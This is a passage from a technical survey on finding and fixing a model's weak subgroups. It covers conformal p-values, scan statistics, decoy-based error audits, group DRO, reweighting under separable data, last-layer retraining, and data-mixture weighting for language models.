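If five regions have p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.055, 0.3 and 0.7, and the limit is 10%, the thresholds are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure flags the first three regions. If the regions overlap, a more cautious version divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N for N regions, which is 2.28 here, and flags only the first. Cherian and Candès prove that the ordinary thresholds are enough for their test in large samples, even with overlapping groups, if each prediction is either right or wrong.

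They applied the procedure to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. With a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, it flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25 for a false positive rate at least 5 points above the average. This limit holds on average over repeated audits, so the share of false alarms in any one audit may be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share.

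### Ranking target errors against a calibration set

Ali and colleagues obtain p-values for regions without assuming anything about how the model works or how its errors are distributed. Their method needs a score that grows with the model's error, such as the distance between the predicted and true values. It also needs a calibration set of held-out source data and a labelled sample from the target. For a given list of regions, it has four steps:

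1. In each region, rank every target point's score among the calibration scores. If the region has m calibration points, the rank of target point j is πⱼ = (1 + number of calibration scores no higher than j's) / (m + 1), with ties broken at random.
2. Take 1 − πⱼ as the point's p-value.
3. Compute the region's p-value as twice the average of its points' p-values.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the regions, with the more cautious thresholds if they overlap.

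If a region has 99 calibration points and a target patient's error is higher than 94 of them, the rank is 0.95 and the p-value, called a conformal p-value, is 0.05. When nothing has changed in the region, a new patient's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the ranks are uniform between 0 and 1 (after a small random adjustment), even if the model is poor.

The doubling in step 3 is necessary because the p-values in a region depend on each other. They share a calibration set, and if its errors happen to be low, every target point looks bad. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can make Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, give a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5% when there are three times as many test points as calibration points. *Combining p-values via averaging*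 (2012) studies averaging p-values without assuming independence, and *Testing with p*-values* (2020) explains that the factor of two allows for any form of dependence.

This protection makes the test very weak. The average p-value in an unchanged region is about 0.5, which doubles to 1. For the doubled value to reach 0.05, the average must fall to 0.025, so a typical target error must exceed 97.5% of the calibration errors in its region. More data does not help, because the average converges to a fixed value as the region grows.

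In the readmission example, the model's error in region B is 20% in the source and could be 60% in the target. Suppose the score is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The correct predictions then have an average p-value of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1, so the region's p-value is

2 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.60.

Even if every prediction in B were wrong, the p-value would be 0.2. An ordinary comparison of the two error rates, with 100 patients from each hospital, would give a p-value below one in ten million. The ordinary test in step 3 is therefore the better choice for a practitioner with a short list of regions and right-or-wrong errors. The averaging method suits continuous scores and very large changes. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) found that reducing each group to a single random point, another way to get valid p-values,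 can also greatly reduce power.

### Scanning for the worst region

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their first method can miss real changes, and they offer a second for finding the single worst region. The first method detects regions where errors have grown since calibration. The second can also select a region that was already hard in the source, because it ranks each target point against the whole calibration set instead of only the part in the same region.

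The scan converts each rank to a Z-score, Zⱼ = Φ⁻¹(πⱼ), which follows a standard normal distribution if the target is like the source. A rank of 0.5 becomes 0, and a rank of 0.975 becomes 1.96. The score of a region R with |R| target points is

Z_R = (1/√|R|) × Σ Zⱼ,

summed over the points in R. The scan returns the region with the highest value of

Z_R − Cσ × √(d × log(en / max(|R|, d))),

where n is the number of target points, σ is the standard deviation of the Z-scores, e is 2.718, and C is a constant that the user sets. The complexity d is the VC dimension of the collection of regions, meaning the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For intervals on a line, d is 2. For balls in a space with nine dimensions, it is 10.

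The second term is a penalty that is larger for smaller regions. There are many more ways to choose a small region than a large one, so the highest-scoring small region is more likely to look bad by chance. Suppose n = 10,000, d = 10, and C and σ are both 1. A region of 50 points with an average Z-score of 1.0 has a Z_R of 7.1, and a region of 500 points with an average of 0.3 has a Z_R of 6.7. The penalties are 7.9 and 6.3, so the scan selects the larger region even though its Z_R is lower. Spotlight's minimum slice size serves a similar purpose more crudely.

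Ali and colleagues tried the scan on forecasts of COVID-19 in 3,140 US counties, using circles around each county as the candidate regions. In mid-April 2021, when cases rose sharply in Michigan, the scan returned a region that covered the whole state. Only a few of the counties with the highest individual errors were in Michigan. But a region could contain up to a quarter of all counties, so covering one state was not a demanding test.

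The scan always returns a region, even when the model has no weak region. The practitioner therefore still has to test the returned region on target labels that the scan did not use.

### Weak labels

Both methods need labels from the target, because without them there are no errors to rank. Weak labels can be enough. If the label is a set W of possible answers, Ali and colleagues replace the true score with the most optimistic one,

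s_min(x, W) = the lowest s(x, y) for any y in W.

Suppose a model predicts that a review has two stars. The true rating is four, but the label only narrows it to three, four or five. The true error is 2, and the optimistic error is 1. If the label had also allowed two, the optimistic error would have been 0.

The ranks remain valid as long as the calibration and target sets get their weak labels from the same process. If the target labels are vaguer than the calibration labels, the optimistic errors shrink and may hide a real failure, and if they are more precise, the errors grow and may cause a false alarm.

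Even when the process is the same, vaguer labels carry less information. In retraining experiments on Amazon reviews, using the scan to choose which data to add worked better than picking the points with the highest errors when the weak labels contained 1.2 ratings on average, but sometimes worked no better when they contained 1.5.

### How large an effect must be

Ali and colleagues also work out when a hard region is detectable at all. They assume that the Z-scores are independent and normal, with an average of μ inside one region of k target points and 0 elsewhere. Up to a constant, μ has to exceed

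σ × √(d × log(n/k) / k).

Well above this threshold, the scan recovers the region with few mistakes, without needing μ or k as inputs. Below it, no method can do so reliably for every collection of regions of that complexity. For some collections, any method has at least a one-in-four chance of making k or more mistakes, counting points wrongly included or left out, which is no better than the k mistakes it would make by returning no points.

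With n = 10,000 and d = 10, the threshold is about 0.24σ for a region of 500 points and 1.03σ for a region of 50. When σ is 1, a shift of 0.24 puts the region's median target error above about 60% of calibration errors, and a shift of 1.03 puts it above about 85%. The shift must be 4.2 times as large in the smaller region, mostly because an average over fewer points is noisier, and partly because the search includes more small regions than large ones.

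Much of this requirement comes from searching for the region. If the practitioner had named the region of 50 points in advance, an ordinary test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.35σ. The comparison is rough because the theorems do not specify the constant in the threshold. For the same reason, 0.24σ and 1.03σ show how the difficulty changes with size but are not exact sample-size rules.

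Detecting that a hard region exists and locating it have almost the same threshold here, although detection is often easier in other problems. A practitioner with strong enough evidence that a hard region exists can therefore usually locate it too.

#### Why refitting pays in the same range

The threshold also indicates when it is worth correcting the model. Ali and colleagues consider a model whose errors average μ in the hard region and 0 elsewhere. The correction uses the scan to find the region, then shifts all predictions there by the average error. If nobody corrects the model, the total squared error from the hard region is kμ². After the correction, up to a constant, it is at most about

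σ² × d × log(nμ² / (dσ²)).

This remaining error comes mainly from uncertainty about which points belong to the region.

If μ = 0.5σ, with n and d as before, the error remaining after refitting is about 55σ² whatever the size of the region. Without refitting, the error is 125σ² for a region of 500 points, so refitting helps. For a region of 50 points it is only 12.5σ², and a correction would probably do more harm than good. In general, the correction reduces error when kμ² exceeds σ² × d × log(n/k), up to a constant. Dividing both sides by k and taking square roots gives the detectability threshold again, so this kind of correction can't improve a region that is too small or too mild to locate.

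This result concerns a constant correction within one region. Retraining a neural network on more data could help even if the region is slightly wrong, because examples just outside it may be useful too.

### Using decoys to set the bar

A practitioner can also measure how large a difference in error rate arises by chance, by testing groups made at random. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) does this with JANUS, a method for auditing the errors of language models. JANUS takes a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the error rates on examples with and without each property. It then shuffles the properties' yes and no labels at random among the examples. The shuffled properties, called decoys, have the same group sizes as the real ones but no connection with the errors.

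JANUS sets a threshold for the difference in error rates by comparing how many real properties and how many decoys exceed it. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings is

(L/K) × (decoys above the threshold) / (real properties above the threshold).

Suppose there are 40 properties and 200 decoys. At a threshold of 15 percentage points, 10 decoys and 8 properties pass, so about 2 of the 8 properties (25%) could be due to chance. At 25 points, 1 decoy and 4 properties pass, and the estimate falls to 5%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. It then checks the properties that pass on held-out examples, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

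Repantis and colleagues audited Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions. They built one set themselves, in which the model had to find a code by looking up entries in linked tables. The other two were samples from the public benchmarks MuSiQue and LongBench v2. The last column gives the chance that JANUS would confirm a single real difference of 15 points, estimated from simulations with the same sample sizes.

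| Questions | Wrong answers | Properties tested | Confirmed | Chance of confirming a 15-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 58 of 160 | 10 | 6 | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 66 of 150 | 7 | 0 | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 59 of 115 | 41 | 0 | 3.8% |

Five of the six confirmed patterns reflect the same difficulty, which the researchers had created deliberately. The model's error rate was 65.0% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others.

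In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery data. Only one exceeded the 95th percentile of the decoys, and it failed on the held-out data, where its difference shrank from 36 points to 5. SliceLine, which had no such check, returned groups from LongBench v2 with error rates of up to 93%.

The held-out check would not have been enough by itself. Three of the 20 properties passed it, but about four would have passed by luck even if none were related to the errors. With only 58 held-out examples, an unrelated property has at least a one-in-five chance of showing a 10-point difference in the right direction.

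Decoys had no clear advantage over standard methods. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with ordinary permutation tests confirmed the same six patterns and none on the public benchmarks. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that every finding would be false, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs with the LongBench v2 properties, compared with 1.4% for the standard procedure. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to about 3.7%.

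### When nothing is confirmed

With samples this small, a negative result is weak evidence that a pattern is absent. The last column of the table gives the difference needed for an 80% chance of confirming a real pattern, which was about 36 points in the first two audits and 46 in the third. Larger samples help, but the number of labels needed rises quickly as groups get smaller. Suppose a property applies to a tenth of the examples, and the error rate is 55% with it and 40% without it. The held-out set alone then needs about 780 examples for an 80% chance of showing a difference of at least 10 points, according to the planning formula of Repantis and colleagues.

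To show that a region is safe, a practitioner needs a different test, whose null hypothesis is that the model performs poorly there. Cherian and Candès provide such a test for many overlapping groups at once and limit the chance of wrongly certifying even one. In one of their simulations, the test certified 14.5% of the groups that met the standard when it had 100 held-out examples, and 70.9% when it had 1,600.

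## Reweighting hard groups during retraining

After finding a hard group, and ideally confirming it on new labels, a practitioner can retrain the model to give that group more influence. If they know how common each group is in the target, they can reuse the group weights from the estimates of target error. Otherwise, most methods either give every group equal influence or give the most to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

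### Three ways to balance groups

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to equalize the influence of classes or groups. The figures below show them applied to the four groups in Waterbirds.

- **Subsetting** discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795.
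- **Upsampling** keeps every image but first picks a group at random, with equal chances, and then an image from that group. A given waterbird on land comes up about 62 times as often as a given landbird on land.
- **Upweighting** draws images at their natural rates and multiplies the loss on each by a weight, which is about 62 for waterbirds on land and 1 for landbirds on land.

Upsampling and upweighting minimize the same loss on average but can affect training differently. With upweighting, images of waterbirds on land come up rarely but each changes the network a lot, whereas upsampling repeats the same few images with ordinary-sized steps. Subsetting avoids both problems but throws away 95% of the data.

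The choice of balancing method can greatly affect worst-group accuracy. When Hill and colleagues balanced the groups in CelebA and CivilComments by upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training. Upweighting had the same effect on MultiNLI. Subsetting did not cause this collapse, but it can do harm when used to balance classes instead of groups. In Waterbirds, balancing the classes this way cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 and leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

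### Group DRO

Groups of equal size can still differ in difficulty, so equal weights may leave one of them behind. Group DRO adjusts the weights to the losses instead. It looks for the model f that minimizes

max over g of L_g(f),

where L_g is the average training loss in group g. The same objective can be written with weights q_g that are never negative and add up to 1:

min over f, max over q, of Σ q_g L_g(f).

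The two forms agree because the worst choice of weights puts everything on the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues solve the second form by alternating between two updates. One adjusts the weights,

new q_g ∝ old q_g × exp(η × L_g),

and rescales them to add up to 1. The other takes an ordinary training step on the model, with each group's gradient multiplied by its weight. The step size η sets how fast the weights react.

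Suppose an easy and a hard group both start with a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. The update gives

easy: 0.5 × exp(0.02) = 0.510
hard: 0.5 × exp(0.12) = 0.564

and after rescaling the weights are 0.475 and 0.525. Ten such steps with unchanged losses would bring them to 0.27 and 0.73. Once the hard group's loss drops below the easy group's, the weights start to move back.

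An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version changes the weights gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They compared its worst-group accuracy with that of upsampling, after tuning every method for worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | Upsampling | Group DRO |
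|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, balancing alone produced most of the gain. On MultiNLI, upsampling did worse than ERM, apparently because it gave the rarest group too much weight and the others too little.

Group DRO's lead over balancing can be smaller than this. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces benchmark figures in which group DRO scores 78.6% on Waterbirds and resampling scores 77.7%. On CelebA the scores are 89.0% and 87.4%, and on MetaShift both methods score 85.6%. Park and colleagues keep the worst-group loss but add a term that acts on the embeddings. The term penalizes the final layer for relying on the direction that separates backgrounds within a class, and rewards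 it for relying on the direction that separates classes on the same background. With this term, worst-group accuracy was 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 86.7% on MetaShift.

If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, ordinary training with the right fixed group weights can find the model with the lowest worst-group loss. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which the best model has a worst loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

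#### Allowing for small groups

A low training loss predicts performance on new examples less reliably in a small group than in a large one. In one of the group DRO models that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. They therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data.

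With C = 2, the addition is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training lowers the loss on the small group further. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4, the adjustment was too large, and small groups did better while large ones did worse.

### When the groups are unknown

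Without group labels, DRO can still protect any group above a certain size. The usual tool is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share α of the examples:

CVaR = (1/αn) × (sum of the αn largest losses).

CVaR gives the αn training examples with the highest loss 1/α times their ordinary weight and gives the rest zero weight. With α = 5%, the worst 5% of examples each get 20 times their ordinary weight, and the CVaR is their average loss. No group that makes up at least 5% of the training set can have a higher average loss than that. Lowering the CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on the average training loss of every such group, even if nobody has identified the groups.

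CVaR is pessimistic, because the worst 5% of examples need not form a group that could ever dominate a real population. Sagawa and colleagues warn that training against a broad set of distributions can produce models that guard against implausible ones. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) lists CVaR among several methods that search for the worst distribution near the training data, and the next difficulty affects all of them.

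#### Attraction to wrong labels

The examples with the highest losses often include mislabelled ones, as do those flagged by a model's errors. Suppose a training set has 9,500 majority examples, 200 of them mislabelled, and 500 correctly labelled minority examples. A model that relies entirely on the shortcut gives the wrong answer on all 500 minority examples and disagrees with the 200 wrong labels, each time with 90% confidence. The loss is −log 0.1 = 2.3 on all 700, so CVaR can't separate the two kinds.

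The problem gets worse as the model learns the true rule, because the objective then pushes it harder to fit the wrong labels. If the loss on the minority falls to 1.0 while the loss on the mislabelled examples stays at 2.3, all 200 mislabelled examples are among the worst 500 and receive 40% of the weight.

DORO discards a fraction of the examples with the highest losses before it looks for the worst case (*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). In the example, discarding the top 2% late in training removes exactly the 200 mislabelled examples. At the start, when all 700 losses are equal, it would remove about 143 correctly labelled minority examples and 57 mislabelled ones.

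Group DRO averages the loss within each group, so a few wrong labels in a large group have little effect, but this doesn't protect a small group whose definition includes the label. If 1% of the landbirds on land in Waterbirds were mislabelled as waterbirds, those 35 images would be grouped with the 56 real waterbirds on land and make up 38% of the group with the highest loss. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) studies this situation theoretically and gives an algorithm for known groups with arbitrarily wrong labels, but only for a model that consists of a single neuron.

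### Why weights can lose their effect

A large neural network can usually fit every training example. Training then doesn't have to trade one group's loss against another's, so the group weights may stop mattering. The argument is easiest to follow for logistic regression on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier classifies perfectly.

Let θ be the classifier's parameters, x an input and y its label, +1 or −1. The margin m = y × (θ·x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)).

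1. Suppose θ classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying θ by a number c above 1 multiplies every margin by c. Every loss falls, but every prediction stays the same, so training never reaches a minimum and θ keeps growing.
2. For large margins, the loss on an example with weight w is close to w × exp(−cm), which equals exp(−(cm − log w)). The weight thus has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin.
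3. The number log w is fixed while cm grows. A weight of 100 subtracts 4.6 from the margin, which matters if the margin is 5 and hardly matters if it is 500.
4. In the end almost all the remaining loss comes from the examples nearest the boundary. The direction of θ approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, and that direction depends only on where the examples lie.

If one example has margin 1 and weight 1 and another has margin 2 and weight 100, the second contributes about 40 times as much loss as the first at c = 1, but about 1/220 as much at c = 10.

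Zhai and colleagues extend this result to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. It holds as long as the training loss goes to zero, the direction of θ converges, and no weight goes to zero.

They prove a similar result for regression with squared loss, by a different argument. Each training step moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters that such steps can reach from a given start fits all the labels exactly. The weights therefore affect the path training takes, but not the parameters at which it fits the labels. To illustrate, they trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all ended at the same parameters. The proof carries over to very wide networks, though these are a special case that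 may not represent the networks people use.

#### Evidence from ordinary networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested the idea on a network that tells cats from dogs. They trained it for 1,000 epochs with each of 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights had a strong effect early on, but by the end they had no clear relation to the share of test images that the network classified as dogs.

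Models trained with different weightings also gave similar predictions on individual images. After a majority vote over nine random seeds for each weighting, 82% of the weightings gave the same label on an average test image. Among models trained with the same weighting but different seeds, the figure was 78%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the vote removes some noise from the first, but varying the relative weights over a 65,000-fold range evidently changed the predictions very little.

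### Making weights count again

An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, which stops θ from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but that dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalize large parameters, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same difference. Byrd and Lipton point out that the real influence of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, and the theory of weighting does not specify how strong to make it.

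The penalty also has to be strong enough to keep the training loss from getting very low. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a penalized wide network still reaches a very low training loss, its predictions stay close to those of unpenalized ERM. For regression, the gap is at most on the order of the square root of the training loss.

Sagawa and colleagues had seen this pattern in practice. Each cell in the next table gives worst-group test accuracy for ERM, then for group DRO. The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one.

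| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regularization, to convergence | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI, but it still gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

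Regularization without reweighting made ERM much worse on the two image datasets. Under a strong penalty, the network could no longer fit every training image of Waterbirds, and ERM's accuracy dropped first on the smallest groups. Its worst-group accuracy on the training images was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularization and reweighting help only in combination, because the penalty forces a trade-off between groups and the group weights determine which groups lose accuracy.

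Early stopping works similarly, by ending training while the weights still matter. Zhai and colleagues doubt that it is a general solution, because even with early stopping, reweighting often fails to beat ERM on realistic data.

Subsetting avoids the problem because discarding examples can change which ones lie nearest the boundary. Upsampling only adds copies at existing points, so the boundary with the largest margin stays the same. The theorem does not cover subsetting, because discarding an example sets its weight to zero.

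Another option is to change the loss. Zhai and colleagues describe losses that fall as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. If the loss is 1/m², where m is the margin, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10, so the weight still matters however large the margin gets. Related methods require larger margins for smaller groups.

### Last-layer retraining

Retraining a whole network under strong regularization takes a lot of tuning. Last-layer retraining is much less work. It trains the network by ERM, freezes everything except the final linear layer, and refits that layer on held-out data. The method assumes that the ERM-trained network already represents the bird as well as the background, and that the errors come from how much the final layer relies on each. It can't fix a network whose embedding contains no information about the bird.

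Hill and colleagues distinguish three main versions.

| Method | Held-out data for the final layer | Labels needed there |
|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | Equal numbers from every group | Class and group |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | Equal influence for every class | Class |
| Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) | Natural proportions, with more weight on examples that the first model gets wrong | Class |

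AFR gives held-out example i a weight proportional to

(1/n_y) × exp(−γ × pᵢ),

where n_y is the number of held-out examples in its class, pᵢ is the probability that the ERM model assigns to the correct class, and γ is a setting of 0 or more. At γ = 0 only the class balancing remains. With γ = 4, an example given a probability of 0.10 gets exp(4 × 0.85), or about 30, times the weight of one given 0.95.

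Suppose a class has 1,000 held-out examples. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on 950 majority examples and 0.10 on 50 minority ones. The minority's share of the weight is

50 × 30 / (50 × 30 + 950) = 61%,

up from 5%, without any group labels. As in XRM, the signal survives because the examples were held out. A mislabelled example also gets a low probability and hence a high weight, but the formula limits the damage, since at γ = 4 no example can have more than exp(4), or about 55, times the weight of another in its class.

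#### A puzzle and a rejected explanation

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that last-layer retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out set was a random part of the training data, with the same imbalance, which they called a "free lunch". It is unclear why refitting the final layer on similar data should make it rely less on the background.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues began with an explanation based on neural collapse, the tendency of each class's embeddings to shrink towards a single point late in training. That point would lie close to the majority group, which would bias the final layer. Embeddings of held-out data do not collapse in this way, so a new final layer could separate them with the largest possible margin, and under certain conditions the resulting boundary also has the best worst-group accuracy.

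They tested each step and found little support for any of them:

- They measured how much embeddings vary within classes compared with between classes, a ratio that goes to zero under neural collapse. It stayed well above zero on all four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were also of similar size.
- The new final layer approached the boundary with the largest margin extremely slowly and had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps.
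- A group's smallest margin on the held-out data was a poor guide to its test accuracy. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.29 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

The slow approach to the largest margin may also explain why reweighting works in last-layer retraining. The final layer is a logistic regression, so reweighting should eventually lose its effect, but ordinary training ends long before then.

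#### Group balance as the explanation

Their second, simpler explanation is that last-layer retraining helps when the held-out set has a better balance of groups than the training set, and doesn't help otherwise.

To test it, they varied the group ratio (the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups) separately in the training set and the held-out set, using values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and the classes balanced. They trained the ERM models on both sets together, so last-layer retraining had no advantage in data.

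Last-layer retraining gave clear gains over ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and a lower ratio hurt performance. Its worst-group accuracy at a given ratio was very close to that of an ERM model trained at the same ratio. The table gives the correlation coefficients between the two methods' worst-group accuracies.

| Held-out group ratio | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Average |
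|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.915 | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.937 | 0.898 | 0.932 |
| CelebA | 0.793 | 0.929 | 0.348 | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.745 |
| CivilComments | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MultiNLI | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.871 | 0.795 |

The average is above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments and clearly lower on the other two. The experiments cover only five ratios, so a single low value such as 0.348 may be noise. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, because the best mix for that dataset contains more of the majority groups. Equal group sizes are therefore a sensible default, but not always the best choice.

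The result was the same when the datasets kept their natural proportions. On all four datasets, last-layer retraining on data with the same proportions, without any balancing, either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's.

Hill and colleagues instead attribute the earlier successes to hidden improvements in balance. For CelebA and CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues trained the first model with class upsampling, which lowers worst-group accuracy on those datasets and so made the baseline easier to beat. For Waterbirds, they took the held-out data from the official validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. AFR's weights also balance the groups, as the 61% in the example shows.

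Class-balanced retraining of the last layer still brought worst-group accuracy up to that of the best class-balanced ERM model, even when the first model was trained with a poor balancing method. On CelebA, for example, it repaired a very poor model trained with upweighting. In a few combinations it beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation. It did not help on MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size and ERM beat every version.

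Given this result, a practitioner's effort is better spent on the held-out data than on the algorithm. DFR with a few hundred group-labelled examples can achieve much of what group DRO does with group labels for the whole training set. Hill and colleagues expect versions of DFR without group labels to reach at most about the same worst-group accuracy. They leave open why ERM learns the true feature even when a shortcut is available, though the whole method depends on this.

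### Which groups to reweight

So far, each group has been defined by a combination of label and shortcut. In practice, someone who notices that a model does worse for women than for men may rebalance by sex instead. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, ICML 2025) shows that this can fail even when the gap is real.

They started from a chest X-ray model whose accuracy differed between the sexes. Rebalancing by sex had not helped. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and electrocardiogram wires as shortcuts, and that these appeared at different rates in men's and women's images. The accuracy gap disappeared when the rates were the same for both sexes in the test images.

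Alloula and colleagues recreated this structure in four datasets. In their X-ray version, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, the shortcut is a pacemaker, and the visible groups are the two sexes. The shortcut matches the label in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other, but is unrelated to the label in the test set. They trained 306 models, using several mitigation methods and up to 15 ways of dividing the data into groups.

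The next table gives accuracy across the visible groups (the sexes, in the X-ray version), averaged over group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used for reweighting | Accuracy in the worse visible group | Gap between visible groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Visible group | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Visible group and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
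| Shortcut, visible group and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Reweighting by shortcut and label reduced the gap between the visible groups far more than reweighting by the visible groups did. The small losses in the second and third rows are within the variation between runs. But across datasets and methods, using the visible groups lowered overall test performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

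The shortcut is right 80% of the time for the sex on which the model does worse, so a model would still learn it even if reweighting gave that sex all the weight. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of shortcut and label makes the shortcut right on only 50% of the weighted training data.

Alloula and colleagues generalize this by calculating how close each set of groups can bring the weighted training data to the test distribution. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence starts at 0.527, and weighting the visible groups doesn't change it. It falls to 0.113 with groups defined by shortcut and label, and to zero when the visible attribute is added to the definition. Models did better when the divergence was smaller, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value.

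Splitting the right groups into finer ones made no significant difference. Mislabelling up to 10% of the group labels did little harm, and group DRO and resampling still did better than ERM when more labels were wrong. Reweighting random groups was generally worse than not reweighting, which suggests that a practitioner who doesn't know the cause of the failures should not reweight.

The calculation requires knowing the test distribution and the shortcut, and researchers rarely know both outside a constructed dataset. The study also covers only spurious correlations, and a group that does badly because it is rare might well benefit from direct reweighting. Within those limits, the study gives a strong reason to look for the cause of a gap, for example with slice discovery, before choosing groups. In the collapsed-lung data, the groups to reweight would be the combinations of chest drain and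 diagnosis, even if a different characteristic first revealed the problem.

### Worst-group weighting in language models

Developers of large language models have adopted the same idea, with topics, tasks or sources of text as the groups. The groups are usually known, but losses on different kinds of text are not comparable. Some text is harder to predict however good the model is, and plain group DRO would give that text the most weight.

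DoReMi (2023) sets the mix of sources for pretraining by running group DRO on a small model. It subtracts a reference model's loss from the small model's loss on each source, so that a source gets more weight only if the small model can still improve on it. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) finds that such weights can swing widely when the model sees each text only once, and may need a large part of the training data to settle.

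Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, do without a reference model. They give more weight to the target tasks that are improving most slowly, measured by

(loss before the step − loss after it) / loss before the step.

If one task's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.8 (5%) and another's falls from 2.00 to 1.98 (1%), GRAPE gives the second task more weight because it has improved by a smaller percentage, even though its loss is lower. GRAPE then draws more training text from the sources whose gradients help the slow tasks. In one set-up with seven sources and six tasks, this added about 15% to the gradient computations. Fan and colleagues report better results on six reasoning benchmarks than with earlier ways of setting the mixture, for models of up to 0.7 billion parameters.

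#### Reinforcement learning

Later in training, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, and training favours those that score above the average for that question. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji et al., 2026) explains why group DRO does not transfer directly to this setting. If all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, none is above average and the loss is about zero, so a task the model always fails has the same loss as one it always solves.

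Ramesh and colleagues base the weights on the rewards instead. With rewards alone, nearly all the weight went to the worst task until another task became worse, and one of three tasks got almost no training after the early steps. They therefore combine each task's reward with its recent improvement, so that a weak task gets less extra weight if it is already improving.

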